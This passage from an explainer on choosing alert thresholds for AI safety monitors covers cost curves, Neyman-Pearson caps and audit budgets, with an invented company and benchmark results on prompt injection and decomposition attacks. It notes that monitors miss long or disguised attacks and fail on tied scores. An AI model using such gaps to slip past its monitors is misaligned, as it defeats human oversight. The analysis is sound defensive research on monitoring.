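These are some of the test results, with the weighted error in the last column:

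| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary requests | False alarms, short hard cases | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
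| Plain attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as the two language models, although the error bars are wide, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It did worst on the attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

The weighted error can hide a serious weakness. The plain attention probe missed 88% of the attacks buried in very long prompts, but this added only about 1.5 percentage points to its weighted error, because long attacks were one of five attack sets sharing a small weight. An average is the right summary if the mix of attacks stays the same, but attackers who learned of this weakness would send long prompts. Some people therefore prefer minimax rules, which minimise the worst case.

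### When nobody knows the costs

The main objection to the expected-cost rule is that nobody has the numbers it needs. Provost and Fawcett, who worked on fraud detection, note that costs and base rates are rarely known precisely and keep changing; the amount of fraud, for example, varies from month to month. These numbers are even harder to estimate for AI monitoring, because the worst harms may never have happened and a company cannot count the harms its monitor misses.

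However, the rule doesn't require exact values for the costs and the base rate. They affect the threshold only through a single number, the slope, and the threshold changes slowly as the slope changes. On the company's curves, doubling the slope raises the threshold by only 0.23.

Suppose the true loss from a miss is $100,000 but the company assumes $50,000. It then sets the threshold at 2.27, and its total cost is 7% above the minimum. If it assumes $200,000, its total cost is 8% above the minimum. Larger errors add more, with an assumed loss of $10,000 raising the total by 60% and one of $1 million doubling it. Misestimating the base rate by a given factor moves the threshold as much as misestimating the loss by the same factor.

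Any threshold implies a cost per miss, even if the company never states one. A company that picks 2.33 because a 1% false positive rate sounds reasonable is acting as if each miss cost about $42,000, so it could check whether it believes that figure.

Cost curves show how a threshold performs across all possible costs and base rates. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, put the costs and the base rate together on the horizontal axis as

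x = base rate × c_FN ÷ (base rate × c_FN + (1 − base rate) × c_FP)

This runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses do. The company is at about 0.17. The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a share of the worst possible cost, which is what the company would pay if the monitor got every item wrong:

y = x × miss rate + (1 − x) × FPR

Each threshold is a straight line that starts at its false positive rate on the left and ends at its miss rate on the right. At any x, the best threshold is the one with the lowest line. The two diagonals represent auditing nothing and auditing everything, so the plot also shows where a threshold is better than having no monitor.

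For the company, the line for a threshold of 2.33 is below both diagonals from x = 0.013 to x = 0.80. The threshold is therefore better than auditing nothing or auditing everything as long as a miss costs between about $6,700 and $2 million. Someone unsure whether a miss costs $30,000 or $300,000 would still know that the monitor was worth using.

A classifier that fails this test is easy to overlook. Drummond and Holte roughly reproduced a published comparison that had used cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. On one dataset, at ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, the classifiers did worse than putting every item in the same class. In the Gemini results, two of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested also failed, with weighted errors of 22% and 38%, mostly because they flagged so many long ordinary prompts. A probe that never flagged anything would have had a weighted error of 8.8%.

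Cost curves don't give a cost in dollars or pick a threshold for someone who is unsure of x. That person can choose a threshold by averaging over the possible values of x. Drummond and Holte describe a 1999 proposal by Adams and Hand, who argued that experts can often put a rough probability distribution over the operating conditions even if they can't name a single value.

The company's total cost rises in proportion to the loss per miss, so when that loss is uncertain, the best threshold is the one for the mean loss. Even a small chance of a very large loss can therefore lower the threshold a lot. If the company thinks that losses of $10,000 and $1 million are equally likely, the mean is $505,000 and the threshold should be 1.5. Using $100,000, which is ten times one figure and a tenth of the other, would give a threshold of 2.04, which is too high.

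Hand's later H-measure also averages over cost ratios, and uses the same distribution of ratios for every classifier. It is meant to replace the AUROC for comparing classifiers, so it can help a company choose between two monitors but doesn't set a threshold for either. The relevance of the comparison also depends on the distribution. A company would learn little from one centred on equal costs if a miss by its monitor is 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

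Decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin developed for medical prediction models, starts from the cut-off probability instead of from separate costs. Someone who would accept up to 1,999 needless audits to catch one harm has a cut-off of 1 in 2,000. The method then calculates a net benefit, which in daily counts is

true flags − false flags × p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the cut-off probability. At the threshold of 2.04, the company has 8.3 true flags and about 2,084 false ones, for a net benefit of 7.3. The monitor is as useful as one that catches 7.3 harms a day and never raises a false alarm. Auditing everything would have a net benefit of −40. A decision curve plots this figure over a range of cut-offs, so people who disagree about the cut-off can each read off their own result. They still need a realistic base rate, because the formula uses the number of true and false flags that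 the monitor would raise in practice.

When the costs are uncertain, the simplest approach is to repeat the calculation over a range of them. Provost and Fawcett do this for a case with five harmless items to each harmful one, where a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. The slope then lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same classifier is best throughout, so choosing it doesn't require exact costs. Over a wider range of slopes, from 0.5 to 3, three classifiers are each best for part of the range, and better cost estimates would be worth getting.

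The invented company's results vary much more:

| Avoidable loss per miss | Cut-off probability | Threshold | Recall | Flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 2.81 | 58% | 257 |
| $30,000 | 0.17% | 2.44 | 71% | 745 |
| $100,000 | 0.05% | 2.04 | 83% | 2,090 |
| $300,000 | 0.017% | 1.67 | 91% | 4,750 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.005% | 1.27 | 96% | 10,230 |

But in every row, the cheapest threshold requires more than the 200 audits a day that the reviewers can do. It would require 200 or fewer only if a miss cost less than about $7,900, so a company that can't tell whether a miss costs $10,000 or $1 million can still be sure that it has too few reviewers.

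## Setting the threshold by a cap on false positives

Under the Neyman-Pearson rule, the company sets a cap on the share of harmless trajectories it will flag, then looks for the test that catches the largest share of harmful ones within that cap. It doesn't need to know how bad a miss would be or the base rate of harmful trajectories.

### The lemma of 1933

The rule comes from statistics, where it is used to decide when to reject a hypothesis. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) looked for a "rule of behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, because they doubted that probability alone could show whether any single hypothesis was true. For a monitor, the hypothesis is that a trajectory is harmless, and rejecting it means raising a flag. Rejecting a true hypothesis is then a false alarm, and accepting a false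 one is a miss.

False alarms alone are easy to control by flagging fewer items. But among tests with the same false positive rate, some catch much more harm than others. The problem is therefore to find the test with the highest recall among those with a false positive rate of at most some cap α.

Let x be whatever the monitor observes about a trajectory. Write f₀(x) for the probability (or density) of x among harmless trajectories and f₁(x) for the same thing among harmful ones. According to the lemma, the best test flags x when

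f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x) ≥ k

where k is the number that makes the false positive rate exactly α. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio.

The proof is short. Call this test A, and let B be any other test with a false positive rate of at most α. Trajectories that both tests flag add equally to both recalls, so only the others matter. Everything that A alone flags has a likelihood ratio of at least k, so it adds at least k times as much to A's recall as to A's false positive rate. Everything that B alone flags has a ratio below k, so it adds at most k times as much to B's recall as to B's false positive rate. Subtracting one from the other gives

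recall of A − recall of B ≥ k × (FPR of A − FPR of B)

A uses the whole cap and B can't exceed it, so the right-hand side is at least zero and B's recall is never higher than A's.

*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a blog post on the lemma, uses economics to explain why the ratio matters rather than, say, the difference between f₁ and f₀. Flagging another small group of trajectories adds some recall and uses up some of the cap. To get the most recall from a fixed cap, the company should start with the groups that add the most recall per false positive, which the likelihood ratio measures. The cut-off k is this ratio at the point where the cap is reached. With a 1% cap, the invented company's k is about 12, so raising the cap by a tenth of a percentage point would add a little over one percentage point of recall.

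Two similar tests with the same false alarm rate can differ in how often they miss a real change. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, someone uses five measurements from a source with a known mean to test whether their spread is larger than it should be. The best test uses the known mean, while a similar test uses the ordinary sample variance, which estimates the mean from the data. Both raise a false alarm 1% of the time. If the spread has doubled, the best test misses the change 42% of the time and the other test misses it 49% of the time.

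### Why the base rate and the costs drop out

The proof doesn't depend on the base rate, because recall and the false positive rate don't. It doesn't depend on the costs of errors either, because the cap already sets how many false alarms are acceptable. Within the cap, more recall is always better, whether a miss costs $1,000 or $1 million.

Like the Neyman-Pearson rule, the expected-cost rule flags everything above some likelihood ratio, but it calculates that cut-off from the costs and the base rate. For the company, this gave a cut-off of 5, which produced a false positive rate of 2.1%. The Neyman-Pearson rule starts with the false positive rate and calculates the cut-off from it.

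The company can often set the threshold using only harmless trajectories, which it has in abundance, without knowing what harmful ones look like. Neyman and Pearson showed that for bell curves with the same known spread, one test is best against every alternative with a higher mean. If harmful scores averaged 2 or 4 instead of 3, the best threshold for a 1% cap would still be 2.33, although recall would be 37% or 95% instead of 75%. Needing only harmless trajectories is a big practical advantage over the expected-cost rule, which also requires the harmful curve, the base rate and the cost of a miss.

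The advantage disappears if different harms push the score in different directions. Suppose a monitor measured only how much an agent writes. An agent that copies out a database might write unusually much, while an agent that skips its safety checks might write unusually little. Neyman and Pearson found that no single test is best against alternatives on both sides, so the company would have to decide how to divide its cap on false positives between high and low scores.

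### Choosing a test and reporting a score

The Neyman-Pearson rule finds the best test for a false positive cap that someone has a reason to choose. People often confuse it with the common practice of reporting a monitor's recall at a fixed false positive rate. Such reports give the recall of an existing score at a conventional cap, such as 1%. They don't show that the score is the best one available or that anybody should use a 1% cap.

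A company might have a good reason for a particular cap, such as a promise to customers that its monitor will interrupt at most one in a thousand of their harmless tasks. *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction in Lung Cancer Surgery* (2026) reports recall at false positive rates of 20% and 30% because the surgeons working on the project, who would use the predictions, advised that catching complications mattered enough to accept that many false alarms. Those rates would be far too high for most AI monitors.

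The lemma also guarantees less about a monitor's score than it may seem to. The best test puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio, and a threshold on the score is the same test only if the ratio rises with the score. Suppose a monitor's ratings had this distribution:

| Rating | Share of harmless trajectories | Share of harmful trajectories | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
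| 9 | 1% | 60% | 60 |
| 8 or lower | 98% | 30% | 0.3 |

With a 1% cap on false positives, a threshold of 10 catches 10% of the harm. Flagging scores of 9 but not 10 catches 60% at the same false positive rate. This could happen if most of the 10s came from authorised security tests, in which the agent openly discusses attacks, while agents that actually misbehave look milder.

The company can fix this by estimating each rating's likelihood ratio from labelled examples and setting the threshold on that ratio instead. The problem shows up on the ROC curve, which should get flatter as the threshold falls. Here the curve gets steeper between 10 and 9. With only a few harmful examples, though, a slight steepening may be due to chance.

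Even a score that passes this check may not give the best possible test. Two trajectories with the same score can differ in ways that appear in the monitor's input but not in its score, and a better monitor could use those differences to catch more harm at the same cap on false positives.

### Caps of 1% and 0.1%

The invented company's likelihood ratio rises with the score, so the company only has to find the threshold that meets its chosen cap. A 1% cap gives a threshold of 2.33, with 75% recall and 1,007 flags a day, five times as many as the reviewers can audit. A 0.1% cap gives a threshold of 3.09, with 46% recall and 105 flags a day, about half of what the reviewers can audit.

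The 1% cap gives higher recall than the 0.1% cap, but recall includes flagged harms that nobody reviews. If reviewers picked 200 of the 1,007 flags under the 1% cap at random, they would find about 1.5 harms a day. With the 0.1% cap, they would find 4.6 and have time left over. They would find even more by starting with the highest scores, but then which trajectories they read would depend on the number of audits, not on the cap.

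Both caps are valid solutions to the Neyman-Pearson problem, because each gives the highest recall possible at its false positive rate. But the rule does not depend on how many reviewers the company has.

### Ties

These calculations assume that the company can reach any false positive rate, which is true when scores have many decimal places. But many language-model monitors give whole-number ratings, so large numbers of trajectories share each score, and a threshold has to include or exclude all of them together.

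Suppose the company caps the false positive rate at 1%. A threshold of 10 flags 0.4% of harmless trajectories and 30% of harmful ones, and a threshold of 9 flags 3% and 65%, so no threshold gives exactly 1%. The company could stay at 10 and leave more than half of its cap unused. It could also flag every trajectory that scores 10 and a random 23% of those that score 9, which brings the false positive rate to 1% and recall to 38%. In the complete version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test flags all items above the cut-off, and flags items exactly at the cut-off with whatever probability brings the false positive rate up to the cap. Varying this probability gives the points on the straight line between the two thresholds on the ROC curve.

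*The Shadow Price of Power* calls the cases where randomising helps "boring, merely-technical complications". That is fair for a finely measured quantity, but with only ten possible scores, moving the threshold by one score can change the false positive rate by more than the cap.

Randomising is hard to defend if a flag blocks someone's work, because two users whose agents did the same thing would be treated differently by chance. It is much easier to defend for audits, because reviewers who can't read all of the 9s have to pick some anyway, and a random choice at least avoids a hidden bias, such as always reading the ones that arrive in the morning.

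It is usually better to break ties with more information. Averaging five ratings from 1 to 10 gives a score that moves in steps of 0.2. The score can also be the probability of a one-word answer. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, ask a model to reply 1 or 0 and use the probability of a 1. This works less well if the model reasons before it answers, because the probability then no longer reflects the model's confidence. In that case, they ask the model for a confidence score between 0 and 100. If ties remain, Gao flags only scores strictly above the chosen value, so that a tied group can't push the false positive rate over the cap.

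None of these rules can fix a monitor that gives its top score to too many harmless trajectories. If a quarter of them get a 10, any threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 25%. The company could stay within a lower cap by flagging a random subset of the 10s, but the monitor's scores wouldn't help it choose which ones.

### A benchmark with a 10% cap

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues found that this problem is common. They tested monitors on 6,219 trajectories covering two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In a prompt injection attack, a tool result, such as an email, contains a malicious instruction, and the agent follows it as though it came from the user.

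The benchmark has 1,165 decomposition trajectories, half of them harmful, and another 582 harmful ones with unrelated requests mixed in. It also has 2,828 injection trajectories. The agent obeys the malicious instruction in 1,881 of these, and ignores it and finishes the user's task in the other 947. The remaining 1,644 trajectories are copies of harmful decomposition trajectories in which the agent refuses partway through. The attacks come from published datasets, but one model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, wrote the rest of each trajectory, including made-up tool results.

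The team compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen are prompts for a general language model, and three use guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A monitor scores a trajectory as it unfolds, and any score at or above the threshold flags the whole trajectory. For each monitor, the team reports the highest recall among thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless trajectories.

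They also measure whether the first flag arrives in time, meaning after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the tool call that carries out the attacker's goal. In one trajectory of 72 messages, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, sets out to send it at message 25, and mails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between messages 25 and 68 counts as timely. This window is typically ten messages for decomposition attacks and only two for injections.

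These are the results for four of the prompts, with Gemma as the monitor:

| What the monitor judges | AUROC, decomposition | Recall | Timely | AUROC, injection | Recall | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest action, by itself | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| The latest action, in context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotes that a first model call selects | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |
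| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |

The monitor that judges the whole conversation has the highest recall on decomposition attacks but fails completely on injections. Every injection trajectory contains a malicious instruction, including those in which the agent ignores it. This monitor reacts to the instruction rather than the agent's response to it, so it gave its top score to 63% of the harmless trajectories, and no threshold could bring its false positive rate below that. Of the 14 prompts, four had no usable threshold for decomposition attacks and nine had none for injections.

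Pramod and colleagues also built a monitor that they left out of the 17. One model call reads the untrusted content and a second gives the verdict. On decomposition attacks, about a quarter of harmless trajectories got the top score, so this monitor had no usable threshold either. According to a follow-up check, this was mostly because the first call's summary biased the second call toward a verdict of harm. At a false positive rate of 25%, the invented company would get about 25,000 false flags a day.

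A 10% cap is very loose, since it would give the company about 10,000 flags a day, fifty times what its reviewers can handle. Most of the monitors could meet it, but few could meet a much stricter one. When the team ran its three main prompts on both kinds of attack with Gemma as the monitor, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold at a 2% cap.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lost recall because its scores were whole numbers. It gave one rating per message, whereas Gemma's score was an average of five. On decomposition attacks, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless trajectories, which is over the cap. A threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of harmful ones. Most other models caught more than 90% with the same prompts. Haiku ranked trajectories about as well as they did, with an AUROC of about 0.95, but no threshold brought its false positive rate close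 to the cap without exceeding it. Flagging all of the 10s and a random 70% or so of the 9s would have raised the false positive rate to the cap, but the benchmark doesn't allow randomising. Haiku also ran on only a quarter of the trajectories, so its figures are less certain.

The timing requirement changes the Neyman-Pearson problem because the best threshold can be stricter than the cap requires. Lowering the threshold never reduces ordinary recall, so the best threshold for ordinary recall uses as much of the cap as it can. But lowering it can reduce timely recall, because the first flag may move to a point before the agent has done anything harmful. The figures in the table are optimistic because they come from picking the best threshold for timing on the test data itself. When the team set the threshold on separate harmless trajectories, the monitor that judges the latest action in context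 flagged only 21% of harmful decomposition trajectories in time, down from 43%.

Nearly all of the untimely flags were early. Of the 21 early flags the team examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email, which is arguably a good moment for a human to look. Ordinary recall is therefore the more useful figure for the invented company, whose monitor only queues trajectories for audit. Timing matters more for a monitor that stops the agent, since stopping it during innocent preparation disrupts real work.

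A false positive rate also depends on which harmless trajectories are used to measure it. Pramod and colleagues kept the thresholds that met the 10% cap on ordinary tasks and applied them to trajectories in which the agent refused as soon as the request became clearly harmful. With most models, monitors prompted to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these trajectories. The benchmark counts every such flag as a false alarm because the agent did nothing harmful. A company that set its threshold on ordinary tasks would therefore go well over its cap if its users often made requests that its agents refuse.

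### Recall at several low rates instead of AUROC

Recall means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for agents that go rogue, includes a guard based on fixed patterns that catches 86% of rogue trajectories but also flags 78% of harmless ones, which *StepShield* calls "operationally useless". Flagging 78% of trajectories at random would catch about 78% of the rogue ones. A language model monitor catches 95% of rogue trajectories with a false positive rate of 5.6%.

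Researchers often report the AUROC because it doesn't require them to pick a false positive rate, but it can rank monitors in the wrong order for anyone who has a cap. In the October 2026 benchmark, one of the prompts that had no usable threshold for decomposition attacks had an AUROC of 0.925. The simplest prompt had a lower AUROC, 0.904, but caught 78% of the attacks within the cap. Gao found similar mismatches in probes. In one case, a change in training lowered the AUROC but raised recall at a 10% cap.

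*PSA*, a post for AI alignment researchers, recommends reporting recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It also recommends plotting the ROC curve with both axes logarithmic, which spreads out the low rates that an ordinary plot crowds together at the left edge.

The idea comes from research on privacy attacks, which try to extract personal information from a trained model. An attack that confidently exposes one person in a thousand and guesses about everyone else can have the same AUROC as one that does very slightly better than guessing about everyone, but only the first is a serious threat. The post's author found attacks easier to compare after researchers began to report recall at very low false positive rates.

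The post's example from AI safety is a set of Anthropic classifiers for detecting sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when they see a certain trigger. Nearly all the classifiers had an AUROC between 97% and 99%, so AUROC hardly distinguished them. Anthropic also published a plot covering false positive rates from 0% to 5%, from which a reader could estimate recall at a false positive rate of 1% but not 0.1%. Someone with a better classifier would have had trouble showing the improvement. A reply under the post supplied the missing table and a logarithmic plot.

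The main drawback of recall at a very low false positive rate is that it depends on only a few harmless examples. The decomposition results above used 525 harmless trajectories, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.19%. Recall at 0.1% would therefore be recall with no false alarms, which one unusual harmless trajectory could change a lot.

Martin and Roger use a less noisy measure called logAUC. It is the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, divided by the largest area possible. The invented company's monitor has an AUROC of 0.98 but a logAUC of only about 0.74, where guessing would score 0.02, which leaves much more room to show an improvement. However, half of the measure's weight falls on rates between 1% and 10%, where the monitor would raise more flags than the company can audit. Recall at several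 separate rates takes up more space in a table, but each reader can look up the rate closest to their own cap.

### The cost hidden in a cap

Critics usually object that a conventional cap hides a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. Neyman and Pearson openly acknowledged this judgement. They recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, and noted that the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals are. They wrote that how to balance the two kinds of error "must be left to the investigator". Their paper mentions a rate of 1% only as an example, saying that a test might reject a true hypothesis "not more, say, than once in a hundred times".

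Under the expected-cost rule, a 1% cap is right only if a miss costs about $42,000. The last column of this table gives the matching cost for other caps, again with unlimited audits at $50 each:

| Cap on FPR | Threshold | Recall | Flags a day | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 105 | $4,300 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 1,007 | $42,000 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 91% | 5,009 | $324,000 |
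| 10% | 1.28 | 96% | 10,009 | $963,000 |

These caps are all conventional, but the costs they imply differ by a factor of more than 200. Researchers may see the choice between reporting recall at 0.1% and at 10% as a matter of presentation, but a company that set its threshold by one cap rather than the other would be making a very different decision about how much harm to accept.

The implied cost of a miss also changes with the base rate. If harmful trajectories became ten times as common, the company's 1% cap would be right only if a miss cost about $4,200. The company would be acting as though each harm mattered a tenth as much as before, even though nobody had changed the threshold or the cap.

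A cap still has some advantages over the expected-cost rule. People who can't agree on how harmful a miss is may be able to agree on how many harmless users they are willing to disturb. They can also check whether the monitor stays under the cap, because harmless traffic is plentiful, whereas the harm from a miss may remain a guess for years. And a cap protects each harmless user equally however common attacks become, whereas the expected-cost rule lowers the threshold as attacks become more common.

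Comparing monitors at a few fixed false positive rates does little harm, but copying one of those rates into production because it looked strict in a results table causes problems for a company. The company estimates that a miss costs $100,000. Each day, moving from a 0.1% cap to a 1% cap would cost it about $45,000 in extra audits and prevent about $286,000 in harm, but only if it had enough reviewers to read every flag.

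## Setting the threshold by the number of audits available

The audit-budget rule is based on the number of audits the company can do, which neither the expected-cost rule nor the Neyman-Pearson rule uses. The company ranks the day's trajectories by their probability of being harmful, then audits from the top of the list until it has used its 200 audits.

On the company's curves, about 200 trajectories a day score above 2.89. At that threshold, the monitor has a false positive rate of 0.19%, a recall of 54% and a precision of 2.7%. Reviewers find 5.4 harms a day and miss 4.6, so audits and misses together cost about $466,000 a day. The expected-cost threshold would lower that to $272,000 but would require ten times as many audits.

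### Why the highest probabilities come first

Suppose reviewers audit a trajectory with a 1% chance of being harmful and skip one with a 3% chance. Auditing the second instead of the first would find 0.02 more harms on average, with no extra audits. Reviewers can keep making such swaps until no skipped trajectory is more likely to be harmful than any audited one. *Ranking the Best Instances* (Clémençon and Vayatis, 2019) proves the general result that, among all ways of flagging a fixed share of items, flagging the items most likely to be positive gives both the highest recall and the lowest false positive rate.

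Only the order of the scores matters here, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities. The company can set its threshold without labelled examples, a base rate or any costs, by finding the score that 0.2% of recent trajectories exceed. But it can't learn its recall this way.

The order is no longer enough when harms differ in size or some audits take longer than others. The company should then rank trajectories by the expected loss averted per minute of a reviewer's time:

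probability of harm × loss an audit would avert ÷ minutes the audit takes

Auditing a trajectory with a 2% chance of a $100,000 harm is worth $33 a minute if the audit takes an hour. Auditing one with a 0.5% chance of the same harm is worth $50 a minute if it takes ten minutes, so the second trajectory should come first. This ranking requires realistic probabilities. It can leave a few minutes unused at the end of the day when the next audit doesn't fit, but that hardly matters with 200 short audits.

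The loss an audit would avert can be much smaller than the loss from the harm. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, found a similar gap when they compared two ways of finding a language model's wrong answers to maths problems: the model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answer, and a probe that read the model's activations during that judgement. When 5% of answers could be reviewed, the probe found more errors in all six tests, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. But when they used the scores to choose which problems the model should solve again, the probe beat the judgement in only one of two experiments. A model that gets a hard problem wrong may well get it wrong again, so the answers most likely to be wrong aren't always the ones most worth another attempt. Similarly, auditing an agent that might be about to leak a file may avert more harm than auditing one that almost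 certainly leaked it an hour ago.

### What one more audit is worth

A trajectory that just reaches the threshold of 2.89 has a 0.64% chance of being harmful. Auditing it prevents an average loss of $637 and costs $50. The next trajectory on the list is almost as suspicious, so the shadow price of an audit, meaning the company's net gain from a 201st audit, is about $587.

Using precision to value an extra audit would give a much higher figure of $2,700, which is 2.7% of $100,000. But this is the average value of the 200 audits, and an extra audit is worth less because reviewers have already audited the most suspicious trajectories.

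The shadow price also comes out of a standard method for maximising something under a limit, the Lagrange multiplier. Let aᵢ be 1 if the company audits trajectory i and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the probability that the trajectory is harmful. As before, L is the loss from a miss and c is the cost of an audit. The company wants to maximise

sum of aᵢ × (pᵢL − c)

while doing no more than 200 audits. The method replaces the limit with a charge of λ for each audit, which changes the problem to maximising

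sum of aᵢ × (pᵢL − c − λ) + 200λ

The company can now decide about each trajectory separately. It should do the audit when pᵢL is greater than c + λ, which means when

pᵢ > (c + λ) ÷ L

The correct λ makes exactly 200 trajectories pass this test. For the company, λ is $637 − $50, or $587. If reviewers had time for every worthwhile audit, λ would be zero and the formula would give the Bayes cut-off, c/L.

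*Audits as Evidence* (2019), which studies how an auditor should investigate employers for discrimination, calls the Bayes cut-off an economic definition of "reasonable doubt". The company would act on a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm if it had unlimited reviewers, but with 16 it acts only when the chance is at least about 1 in 157.

The shadow price falls quickly as the number of audits rises:

| Audits a day | Threshold | Recall | Loss averted by the last audit | Shadow price |
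|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.31 | 38% | $2,240 | $2,190 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 46% | $1,215 | $1,165 |
| 200 | 2.89 | 54% | $637 | $587 |
| 500 | 2.58 | 66% | $255 | $205 |
| 1,000 | 2.33 | 75% | $120 | $70 |
| 2,090 | 2.04 | 83% | $50 | $0 |

A positive shadow price is a reason to hire more reviewers. A seventeenth reviewer would cost about $625 a day and do 12.5 audits, which would avert about $7,700 in harm. The company's costs would be lowest with 167 reviewers, but it would get more than half of the possible saving with 40 and about 85% with 80. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) recommend that card companies make a similar comparison when deciding whether to hire more investigators.

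The shadow price also gives the value of faster audits. With a tool that cut the time per audit by a quarter, reviewers could do 267 audits a day instead of 200. They would find about 0.37 more harms a day, which would be worth $37,000 daily.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed loss from a miss. If a miss cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, the last audit would avert only $64 of loss and the shadow price would be $14. Hiring would still pay, but so narrowly that a small error in the estimates could reverse the conclusion.

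### How the three rules are connected

Like the other two rules, the audit-budget rule flags everything above some likelihood ratio. With 200 audits the cut-off is 64, compared with 5 under the expected-cost rule and 12 under the Neyman-Pearson rule with a 1% cap on false positives. Each rule can produce any of these thresholds if the company changes its inputs. For example, the expected-cost rule would also give the 200-audit threshold, a score of 2.89, if an audit cost $637, and the Neyman-Pearson rule would give it if the cap were 0.19%.

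The Neyman-Pearson cut-off k is a Lagrange multiplier too, but it measures a gain in recall, while λ measures a gain in money.

The rules differ in how they respond to change. This table shows the threshold each would give if one thing changed and the company kept the same costs, cap or number of audits:

| Situation | Expected cost | 0.19% cap on false positives | 200 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
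| As now | 2.04 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Harm is ten times as common | 1.27 | 2.89 | 2.97 |
| Twice the traffic, same share harmful | 2.04 | 2.89 | 3.10 |
| A miss costs ten times as much | 1.27 | 2.89 | 2.89 |

When harm becomes ten times as common, the company should audit more trajectories, but the audit-budget rule keeps the number of audits at 200 and raises the threshold slightly. With more harmful trajectories and no more audits, recall falls from 54% to 51%, and missed harms rise from 4.6 a day to about 49. The shadow price rises from $587 to about $7,600. A company that uses this rule should therefore recalculate the shadow price regularly, because the threshold alone won't show that it needs more reviewers.

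A company can also combine its audit budget with a second limit. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020), a statistics paper on ranking and selection, adds a cap on the share of selected items that are false discoveries, and shows that the stricter limit sets the threshold. If the company's reviewers insisted that at least one flag in twenty be real, the threshold would have to rise to about 3.14. The monitor would then raise 89 flags a day, and more than half of the audits would go unused.

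### Two meanings of "audit budget"

Researchers use "audit budget" for two different limits. For Gulati and Wunder, it is a share of all outputs, whether right or wrong. Pramod and colleagues use the term for a cap on the share of harmless trajectories that a monitor flags, which is the Neyman-Pearson rule under another name. The two are related by

share of all items flagged = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR

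When harm is rare, the first term is very small and the two limits are almost equal. The company's 200 audits are 0.2% of its trajectories, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.19%.

On a typical test set, a limit on the share of all items flagged is much stricter than the same limit on the share of harmless items flagged. If half of the items are harmful and the monitor may flag only 2% of all items, even a perfect monitor can catch only 4% of the harmful items. If the 2% limit applies only to harmless items, a perfect monitor can catch every harmful item. In general, a limit on all flags restricts recall to at most the limit divided by the base rate, the share of items that are harmful.

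For example, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor on 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones. The tuned version caught 72.8% of the unsafe runs at a false positive rate of 5.9%, so it flagged about 42% of the test set. That share is high mostly because more than half of the test runs were unsafe. At the same two rates, the invented company's monitor would flag about 5.9% of its traffic, where nearly all runs are safe. This would produce 5,900 flags a day, nearly thirty times what the company's reviewers can audit.

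The two limits also have different effects during a large attack, because only the limit on all flags fixes the amount of work. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 100,000 trajectories were harmful. A cap of 0.19% on false positives would allow only about 190 false flags, but the monitor would also raise about 540 true ones, so reviewers would have more than 700 flags to read. A limit of 200 on all flags would keep the work manageable, and nearly every audit would find harm, but about 800 harmful trajectories would go unread.

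### What fraud teams find at the top of the list

Banks have chosen alerts this way for years. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises exactly 100 alerts a day, a number based on cost and on how the investigators' work is organised. The usual measure for such systems is precision at k, the share of the k highest-ranked items that are fraudulent. For a fixed k, maximising this share also maximises the number of frauds found.

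The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* gives results for a week of simulated card payments with 100 alerts a day. On average, 29 of the 100 alerts were frauds, about half of the day's frauds. The daily number ranged from 19 to 35 and was lowest on the day with the fewest frauds.

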